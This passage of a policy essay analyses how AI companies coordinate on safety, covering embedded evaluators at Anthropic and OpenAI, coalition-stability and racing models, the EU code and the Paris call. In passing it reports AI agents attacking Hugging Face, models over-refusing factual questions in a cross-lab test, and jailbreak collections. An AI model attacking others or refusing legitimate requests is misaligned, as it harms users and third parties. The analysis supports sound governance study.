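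A follower who knows only the odds expects a contributed token to return 0.75, so they keep their token. But if an informed leader contributes, the follower can rule out a return of 0. The expected return rises to 1.125, which makes contributing worthwhile. A leader who foresees this should contribute even when the return is 0.75, because if both contribute, each ends up with 1.5 tokens instead of one.

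Leading raised both contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the value of a contribution, but it made no difference to the totals when both players knew. A follower who already knows that the value is 0.75 can exploit the leader by keeping their own token while still receiving the return on hers, which leaves the follower with 1.75 tokens and the leader with 0.75. Potters and his colleagues concluded that leadership worked because followers learned from it, and that reciprocity had little effect.

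Leaders' dispositions matter too. *Who Makes a Good Leader?* (Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and colleagues, 2012) found that groups did best under leaders who were inclined to cooperate. These leaders gave more partly because they were more optimistic about their followers, and that optimism also makes them easier to exploit.

The experiments raise the question of what a leading AI company knows that its rivals do not. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy as the first of its kind and reports that other leading developers then published their own versions. Before Anthropic's policy, nobody could be sure that a company could publicly bind itself this way and still recruit staff and win customers, and Anthropic's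 example helped to answer that question.

Rivals might also have concluded from what happened next that a company can loosen a public commitment with little penalty. Anthropic had promised to define each level of risk, including detailed warning signs, before its models reached the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not done so in the detail it first promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that a 2024 revision had superseded the original policy, and the company later pointed out that it did define some thresholds for the higher level.

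### The promises to admit evaluators

Anthropic set a more demanding example on 12 September 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei described the commitment as unilateral and called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same".

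Anthropic soon named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Anthropic pays for the evaluation alone, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

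The right to publish proved harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks, because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. Ten days later it announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work inside the company.

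OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with those Apollo described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and related posts.

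| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | What the agreed assessment needs |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Nothing outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions; METR can dispute them publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
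| Staff conversations | METR had asked for private interviews | Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic has carried out a good part of its pledge. The main gap is model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds these details because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when an assessment really depends on them. Its other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

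In November, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That work does not count towards the pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that it had begun well before and was separate, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the report gives some idea of what readers can expect when evaluators have close access. The evaluators shared their broadest conclusions about risk freely, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's conclusions are a public good, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

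OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. Its evaluators work on defined questions for limited periods, six weeks in Transluce's case, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of employee-like access. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord on outside audits and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may go further.

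Anthropic probably did not persuade OpenAI in the way Hermalin described. In the experiments, an example had little effect on followers who already knew what the leader knew. Amodei justified his proposal by saying that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could see the pace of progress in its own laboratory and knew at least as much about its own agents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said slowing the frontier had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

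OpenAI may instead have learned how risky it was to admit evaluators. By mid-November it could see that its rival Anthropic had admitted METR while withholding its model architecture and keeping a right to redact. This would have made admitting evaluators less frightening and shown how much a company could hold back. But OpenAI also faced other pressures. In the week of the announcement, California sued it over its agents' behavior, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and it had obligations under the accord. It might have admitted evaluators that autumn without Anthropic's example.

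Amodei believes that examples spread mainly through something like market pressure. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that these rivals then almost always become more interested in the practice. A rival may respond this way only to avoid losing recruits, without thinking any better of the practice. His only evidence is his own experience. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's appeal.

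Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The laboratory games leave out this drawback of leading, because giving a token to a shared account does not make the other players speed up.

### Organising the others

Olson's argument makes it hard to explain why some groups that are not privileged still get organised. Richard Wagner, reviewing Olson's book in 1966, argued that people who never form a lobby may still get a law they want, because a politician can win their votes by supplying it. Robert Salisbury extended the idea to private associations in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969). He treated an organiser as an entrepreneur who invests in setting up a group, offers members benefits in return for dues, and keeps going as long as both sides find the exchange worthwhile. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer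 and Oran Young argued in *Political Leadership and Collective Goods* (1971) that a leader supplies a shared good when the contributions he can collect exceed the cost of producing the good and collecting the money. He keeps the surplus, so others may compete for his position.

In the previous section, nobody built the $10 million test because it was worth only $3 million to each of the six companies. An organiser might get it built by asking each company for $2 million and promising to go ahead only if all six sign. Each company then gains $1 million by signing and nothing by refusing, because a refusal ends the project. The organiser collects $12 million and has $2 million left for salaries and an office.

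The threat to abandon the test is weak because, if five companies sign, the organiser has exactly the $10 million that the test costs and could build it anyway. A company that suspects this will hold out and let the other five pay. Organisers therefore need a way to commit to carrying out the threat, or something besides the test to offer members.

Two companies can sometimes run joint safety tests without an organiser. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Felstead cites the exercise as an example of joint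 safety testing.

Neither company had to go first on trust, because each could see whether the other was doing its share and could have withheld its own results if not. The stakes were also fairly low, because the models were already on sale. The exercise therefore shows that close rivals will exchange unflattering findings, but it is weaker evidence that they would show each other unreleased models. It would also be awkward to extend, since six companies testing each other in pairs would need 15 arrangements.

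METR acted as organiser in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No company had to show its models to a competitor. METR gained knowledge and standing, which can motivate a non-profit in place of the surplus that Frohlich and his colleagues described.

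A company that organises its rivals faces legal risks that METR does not. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. A clear answer would have helped every developer, so asking was a small contribution to a shared good.

Amodei has since tried to organise more openly. His September essay urged AI companies to work together on voluntary standards, and he argued that embedded evaluators would make any agreement easier to verify. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei and Altman separately pressed for tighter rules and cited their companies' own voluntary pauses. A political entrepreneur would hope to gain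 standing from such work, and Amodei has become the best-known advocate of embedded evaluators, but someone who simply wanted a safer industry would act in much the same way.

### Why Anthropic went first

Anthropic attributes its leadership to its mission. Amodei writes that the company set out to make the whole industry safer by showing that responsible practices were possible, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. This would explain why Anthropic has repeatedly gone first, with its scaling policy in 2023, its offer to fund tests in 2024 and the evaluators in 2026. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and the mission dates from the company's founding, so it does not explain why he made the promise that September.

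Belief about risk better explains the timing. METR was already studying Anthropic's research when Amodei wrote his essay, and it later estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). This independently supports his claim that progress had sped up. It is less clear how much this belief affects what the company does. We might expect someone who feared a catastrophe within a year to stop building stronger models, but Amodei rejects that course, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

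Staff pressure could have played a part too. Three days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives. By November some employees were asking whether Anthropic should stop training better frontier models even if rivals carried on. Amodei rejected the suggestion and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training, so it could have been a concession to worried staff. But three days is a short time to conceive and write a long policy essay, so Coxon's resignation probably affected at most its timing.

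Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look trustworthy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing by the time of the pledge. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Hashim and colleagues quote critics who accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. But inviting METR to publish findings that Anthropic could not veto was a considerable risk for a company that wanted only a good name before a share sale. The risk may have been smaller than it looks, since news that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before can please investors as well as alarm regulators.

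Commercial interest better explains why Anthropic limited its pledge than why it made one. The company withheld its model architecture and much of METR's evidence where disclosure might have helped competitors. A company indifferent to profit would have had less reason to withhold them, though it might still have worried about speeding up the race. Mission and belief better explain why Anthropic has so often acted first.

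Events over the next few months should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic mainly wanted to reassure investors before the listing, it has less reason to preserve METR's access now that its shares are trading. If it mainly wanted to bring OpenAI along, it should become less enthusiastic if OpenAI lets Apollo's pilot lapse in the spring. The case that Anthropic acted out of mission and belief would be considerably stronger if METR still had its desks there after METR published something that hurt the share price.

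## How large a voluntary coalition can grow

An organiser who wants six rival companies to share safety work has to persuade them to join and then keep them from leaving. Keeping them gets harder as the group grows, because a company that leaves a large coalition can still benefit from a lot of work that others pay for.

Economists study this problem with a test from the theory of cartels. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues asked when companies would stay in a cartel that keeps prices up, given that a company outside it also gets the high price without having to cut its sales. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). Scott Barrett applied this test to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), since nobody can force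 a country to sign one. AI companies are in much the same position where no law requires them to cooperate.

### A coalition of three

Suppose six identical companies can each put effort into a shared safety good. Each company's payoff is the total effort, Q, minus half the square of its own effort. A company acting alone adds effort until more would no longer raise its payoff, which happens at one unit. If all six act alone, the total is 6 and each company's payoff is 6 − ½, or 5.5.

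Suppose some of the companies form a coalition and choose their efforts to maximise their joint gain. In a coalition of *k* companies, another unit of effort is worth *k* to the members together, so each member puts in *k* units. The outsiders still put in one unit each.

| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | – | 5.5 |
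| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | – |

Each of the six would get 18 if all of them joined, compared with 5.5 if there were no coalition. But if one of them left, it would get 25.5 while the other five carried on. A member of a coalition of five would also gain by leaving, as would a member of a coalition of four, which gets 10 inside and would get 11.5 outside. A coalition of three is the largest stable one, because a member gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves, and an outsider would fall from 11.5 to 10 by joining. A pair is also stable, but only because an outsider would get 7.5 whether or not it joined.

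When a company leaves a coalition of *k*, it cuts its own effort from *k* to 1. Each remaining member also cuts its effort by one unit, because it has one fewer partner's benefit to consider. Total effort falls by 2(*k* − 1), which is the benefit the leaver loses, and the leaver saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. Leaving a coalition of three gains a company nothing, since it loses 4 and saves 4, but leaving a coalition of four pays, since it loses 6 and saves 7.5. These amounts don't depend on the number of companies outside the coalition, so the limit would still be three in an industry of sixty.

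A coalition of three raises the six companies' combined payoff from 33 to 57, while full cooperation would raise it to 108. The three companies outside the coalition get the highest payoffs, so each company would rather be one of them.

### Why three is not a prediction

In this example, the companies are identical, they decide once, and each extra unit of effort is as useful as the last. Members carry out the joint plan once they have joined, and no company loses customers to a rival that the safety work has helped. No AI company fits these assumptions exactly, and changing any of them can change the number.

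In the earlier case where each dollar spent on a test saved every company 30 cents, the limit is four companies. Three companies that pay a dollar each get back only 90 cents each, so they would not pay. Four get back $1.20 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop paying and it loses its 20-cent gain, so it stays. A fifth company would gain 50 cents after paying its dollar if it joined, and $1.20 if it stayed out.

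If each dollar spent saved every company only 18 cents, all six would have to pay before anyone gained. All six would stay in, but each would gain just 8 cents. If each dollar saved every company 55 cents, a coalition of two would be enough, and the other four would stay out. The two members would gain 10 cents each, although full cooperation would bring every company $2.30. Barrett found the same pattern in his treaty models, where large agreements hold together mainly when there is little to gain from them. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the agreement requires very little of them.

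The limit also depends on how far ahead companies look. The test assumes that a departing company expects everyone else to stay. In the six-company example, a member of a coalition of five might foresee that if it left, another would follow, because a coalition of four is unstable. The coalition would then shrink to three, and the first company to leave would get 11.5, less than the 13.5 it got as a member. So five far-sighted companies would stay together. The sixth would still stay out and get 25.5.

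### What can enlarge a coalition

A minimum-participation rule makes an agreement take effect only if enough parties join. When the six companies agree to cooperate only if all of them sign, a refusal leaves everyone with 5.5, while signing brings 18. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption.

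Such a rule protects companies that sign early, because they owe nothing until the others have signed. But it has the same weakness as the organiser's threat to abandon the $10 million test. If five sign and the sixth refuses, each of the five would get 13.5 by going ahead and 5.5 by giving up, so they have reason to go ahead without it. A lower threshold is easier to reach, but the coalition tends not to grow beyond it. With a minimum of four, each of the four members is essential, and the other two companies would do better to stay out.

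Members can also penalize every outsider. In the example, a penalty of 1.5 would keep a coalition of four together, and a penalty of 7.5 would keep all six together. William Nordhaus proposed such a penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the club. He simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without a penalty, he found no stable coalition that cut emissions much more than countries would on their own. With small tariffs, most or all of the regions could form a stable club, although a very high carbon price made this harder.

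The tariff can work as a threat because it also benefits the countries that impose it. A large enough country can gain from a modest tariff if exporters lower their prices to keep selling there, so members have less reason to waive it. However, the scheme would need changes to trade law, and outsiders could retaliate. It also needs enough initial members for access to their markets to matter.

AI companies cannot tax each other. They could refuse to sell computing power or software to a company that stays out of the coalition, but a joint boycott of a competitor would risk an antitrust case. A government with a large market is better placed to penalise outsiders, though the coalition would then no longer be entirely voluntary.

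Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can make continued cooperation depend on past conduct. Suppose all six companies cooperate each year, but one secretly drops its effort from 6 units to 1. The others don't notice until the year ends, so it gets 30.5 that year instead of 18. If they then stop cooperating permanently, it gets 5.5 a year. It gains 12.5 once, then loses 12.5 every year after that. Cheating benefits the company only if it values next year's payoff less than half as much as this year's.

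A company might well do so if it expected a decisive lead within the year. The punishment would also hurt the other five. They could still have 13.5 each if they carried on without the cheat, so they might prefer to forgive or ignore it. Barrett raised this difficulty with treaties, since a threat is weak if those who made it would want to renegotiate. Slow detection also weakens the threat, because the cheat keeps its advantage for longer.

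Differences between companies can help a coalition grow if the companies can pay each other. Suppose one of the six values the total effort ten times as much as each of the others does. Under a joint plan for all six, each company would contribute 15 units of effort, and a small company's payoff would be −22.5. If it stayed out, its payoff would be 70.5. The large company would therefore have to pay each small one 93 to join, or 465 in total. It would still have 322.5 left, compared with 300 if it stayed out while the other five cooperated, so all six can form a stable coalition. Without the payments, no small company would join the large one, even in a coalition of two.

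A company trying to attract others to a coalition might contribute staff, computing power or a larger share of a joint body's budget. A company that contributes this much will probably want more say over what the body does, which can put the others off.

### A race among three laboratories

Companies might also form a coalition to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and decides how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

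A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys all their future profits. A laboratory that arrives earlier gets its profits sooner and has better odds of winning a commercial prize, which represents market leadership. A laboratory that goes slower gives safety research time to catch up.

Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. He measures danger as hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 per cent of a laboratory's expected payoff, 0.25 per cent because profits come sooner and 2.5 per cent because the odds of winning the prize improve. A laboratory that slows down alone makes only its own system safer, and that system accounts for a third of the industry's danger. It will therefore accept the delay only if slowing all three laboratories by a month would remove three times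 that much hazard, about 8.3 per cent. A common rule that slows everyone leaves the odds of winning unchanged, so the companies together would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.25 per cent.

Gan takes several starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. He assumes the prize makes up half the industry's value at the end of the race. He then sets the advantage of arriving early so that racing laboratories choose to put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research. At that setting, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

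A common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint profits would cut research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is close to a halt. The race would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. The laboratories would finish at all only because their computing power doubles every six months in the model. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

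The table gives the results when a rule binds one laboratory and the other two respond as they like.

| Research allowed under the rule | Research by the two free laboratories | Risk if one is bound | Risk if all three are bound | Share of the risk reduction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Binding one of the three laboratories therefore achieves slightly less than a third of what a common rule would. The two unbound laboratories slow down somewhat because a competitor has slowed, but they still compete with each other.

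Gan's equations imply a much larger effect if the strictest rule binds two laboratories and leaves one free. With no close rival, the free laboratory can cut its research to about 4 per cent of computing power and still have roughly an 86 per cent chance of the prize. By a rough calculation, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 17 per cent, a reduction more than four-fifths as large as under a common rule. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether the companies left outside are racing each other. But each restrained laboratory would have only about a 7 per cent chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all complied, so neither would want to remain bound while another was free.

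Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion depends on his assumption that each laboratory picks one research share for the whole race, so it cannot slow down on condition that its rivals do the same and speed up if they cheat. Fudenberg and Koh let firms adjust to each other during the race, and in their model pacing can be an equilibrium. Gan's pessimism is more plausible if laboratories cannot see how much research their rivals are doing.

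In the model, shared safety work would also make the laboratories race faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which would put the chance at 66 per cent and undo about a quarter of the improvement.

These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent risk is a judgement by forecasters, and many AI researchers would put it much lower. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, and a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay for a hazard cut of 1.7 per cent instead of 8.3. When the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, he finds no setting of the contest in which laboratories choose the 50 per cent research share.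 He also leaves out companies' revenue from customers during the race. Including it might make them more patient, or give them another reason to want the best model now.

### Who has joined

Developers can join the Frontier Model Forum, sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or sign the Paris call. The code, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance with parts of the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

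The table uses the board listed in the Frontier Model Forum's 2024–2025 report, the European Commission's list of signatories as of August 2025, and the lists published with the Paris call in November 2026.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | EU code of practice | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Member | Signed | Not signed |
| Anthropic | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Not a member | Signed | Signed |
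| DeepSeek | Not a member | Not signed | Not signed |
| Google | Founder | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Member | Refused | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Not a member | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not a member | Safety and security chapter only | Not signed |

Of these ten companies, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have joined every agreement. The match with the six-company example is a coincidence, since the agreements ask for different things and the companies differ widely. Companies that haven't joined didn't necessarily refuse. The Forum admits only companies that can show they have the resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale, which may have ruled out Cohere and Mistral.

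The EU code attracted the most developers in the table and is the only one of the three backed by a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses has to find its own. This makes staying out more troublesome, as Nordhaus's tariff would, but much less directly, because the fine is for breaking the Act and a company can obey the Act without signing the code.

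Meta took that course. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and the copyright terms overreached. Google signed in full, although Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from copyright law, slow approvals and demands that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

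If we take these statements at face value, the dispute was about the code's terms. xAI's choice supports that reading, because a company that only wanted others to do its safety work would be unlikely to sign only the safety chapter. Meta's statement is harder to assess, because a company that wanted to avoid the cost of complying with the safety chapter could also have complained of legal uncertainty.

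The Paris call is broader and vaguer. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and methods for attacking models to find their weaknesses. Companies that had not signed could use these shared safety goods as freely as those that had.

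Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down any model operations within their control, including during training. The shutdown promise doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people download and run. Developers make a weaker promise on outside testing. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that is satisfied with its existing arrangements might not have to change anything.

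The call sets no budget, deadline or minimum number of signatories, and no penalty for breaking a promise or staying out. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. The article also notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit questions how much the call can achieve without wider support, especially from the United States and China. Barrett's result suggests that a more demanding text might have attracted fewer signatures.

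The list of signatories is not settled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says the list is still open. The Dutch government's version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The texts also differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

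Neither Stanciuc nor BetaKit reports a reason from Google or Meta for not signing. The two companies probably don't object to outside checks on principle, since both had agreed to external audits in the White House accord six weeks earlier. They may have disliked the text, preferred to deal with their own government, or not finished their legal review. The American government did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Meta's reasons for rejecting the EU code don't easily apply here, because a declaration without legal force creates much less legal uncertainty.

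Signing requires little of a company, and some companies contribute without signing. Meta signed neither the EU code nor the Paris call, but it belongs to the Forum's threat exchange and gave METR access to an internal model for the pilot study in early 2026. That may well be more than some of the Paris signatories have contributed.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is not very expensive either. The Forum reports operating revenue of $2 million for 2024 and $3 million for 2025. If its six members had provided all the 2025 revenue in equal shares, each would have paid $500,000, a trivial sum for companies of their size. This figure leaves out staff time, grants to the separate AI Safety Fund and the secrets members give up in the threat exchange, all of which are probably a greater burden than the dues. To find out whether a coalition has changed what its members do, we would need to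 know how much they spent on shared work before and after joining, which few of them publish.

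## Benefits reserved for members

A company that cares little about a coalition's public work might still pay $500,000 a year in dues for something only members get. Olson called such an inducement a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether a company contributes and is separate from the shared good itself. Examples from unions are sickness insurance for members, which is a reward, and a rule that nobody may work in a factory without joining, which is a penalty.

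### Selling one thing to pay for another

Olson used selective incentives to explain how lobbies with many thousands of members could exist. The American Medical Association lobbied for all doctors, including those who had never paid it. But members received its journal, attended its conventions and got help when patients sued them. Olson argued that doctors joined for these services and that the association's political power was a by-product.

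A safety body could work in the same way. Suppose it gives six companies confidential briefings on threats, which cost $200,000 per member to produce and are worth $800,000 to each. If it charges $700,000, each company gains $100,000 from the briefings alone, so it has a reason to join even if it doesn't value the body's other work. The body collects $4.2 million, spends $1.2 million on the briefings and has $3 million left for tests that anyone can use.

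The economist George Stigler objected to this theory in *Free Riders and Collective Action* (1974) because a competitor could sell the private service without doing the public work. If another body offered the same briefings for $250,000, each company would save $450,000 by switching, and nobody would pay for the tests. The by-product theory therefore applies only if the organisation offers something that competitors cannot copy. The American Farm Bureau Federation, another of Olson's cases, grew up around government-paid agricultural advisers, whom no other farm lobby could offer.

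A threat exchange is partly protected from competitors because its product is its members' own confidential reports. A competitor could copy the software and the legal agreement, but would still have to persuade the same companies to share their reports. However, the companies could all leave together, and six firms whose safety staff know each other could arrange that without much difficulty. So the exchange can probably support a modest amount of public work, and a large amount only if the members want that work for its own sake.

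Stigler thought companies also join to protect their own interests. Because companies make and need different things, the body may serve the others and neglect one that stays out. A board seat is therefore also a selective incentive.

### How many members a club wants

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) analyzes how many people should share something like a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others have to pay, but eventually the pool gets crowded. The club is the best size for its members when the saving from one more person equals the harm from the extra crowding.

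For a threat exchange, crowding mostly means a higher risk of leaks. Suppose the exchange costs $3.6 million a year to run, and each company that belongs adds $100,000 to every member's expected yearly loss from leaks. With *n* members, each one bears $3.6 million/*n* in running costs and $100,000 × *n* in expected leak losses. Each member's total is lowest, at $1.2 million, with six members. With three or 12, it would be $1.5 million.

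New members also bring reports. If each company's reports were worth $60,000 a year to every other member, the net cost of crowding would fall to $40,000 and the best size would rise to nine or ten. If the reports were worth more than $100,000, existing members would gain from every company that joined. Such a club should therefore welcome companies that have something to report and turn away those that would only receive reports, even if they offered to pay.

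A body that writes open standards has much less reason to stay small, because it has no secrets to leak and wants as many adopters as possible. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes common standards for AI agents, announced in October that it had reached 305 members less than a year after its launch. By comparison, the Frontier Model Forum has six members after more than three years.

### Getting into the Frontier Model Forum

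The Forum's entry rules fit Buchanan's account fairly well. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must first show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company about a year behind the leaders can therefore qualify. It would probably have seen some of the same attacks and dangerous capabilities as the other members, so it would have something to report.

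An applicant also needs a track record on safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It must also have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, and support outside evaluations and research. Companies that meet these conditions are probably less likely to mishandle a rival's secrets, but the conditions also exclude the developers whose safeguards most need improving.

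Finally, members must take part in the Forum's activities and commit to at least three years of financial support. Without that commitment, a company could join, read a year's worth of reports and leave. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. If the rule applied to them from that date, they will be free to leave in May 2027, and whether they stay will make it easier to judge if they value the benefits of membership.

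The Forum's director told a congressional committee in June that it still had six members (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The announcements listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* showed no new member by September. The rules alone do not explain why xAI is not a member. It might fail one of them, object to the terms or see too little benefit in joining.

### What members tell each other

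The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with member companies' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share under the March 2025 agreement. Two companies without such an agreement would have to do similar legal work before exchanging secrets, so access to a finished agreement is itself a benefit of membership.

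Members have since used it to exchange security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 adds that the exchange has helped the Forum write guidance and build test data for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update doesn't give the number of reports or name the companies that made them.

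The number matters because the agreement is voluntary. Members may share reports but don't have to, so a company has a reason to join but not necessarily to report anything. Suppose a report costs a company $50,000 in staff time and embarrassment and is worth $20,000 to each of the other five members. The group gains $50,000 overall, but the company that reports loses $50,000. If all six dues-paying companies can read the reports whether or not they contribute, none of them will write any.

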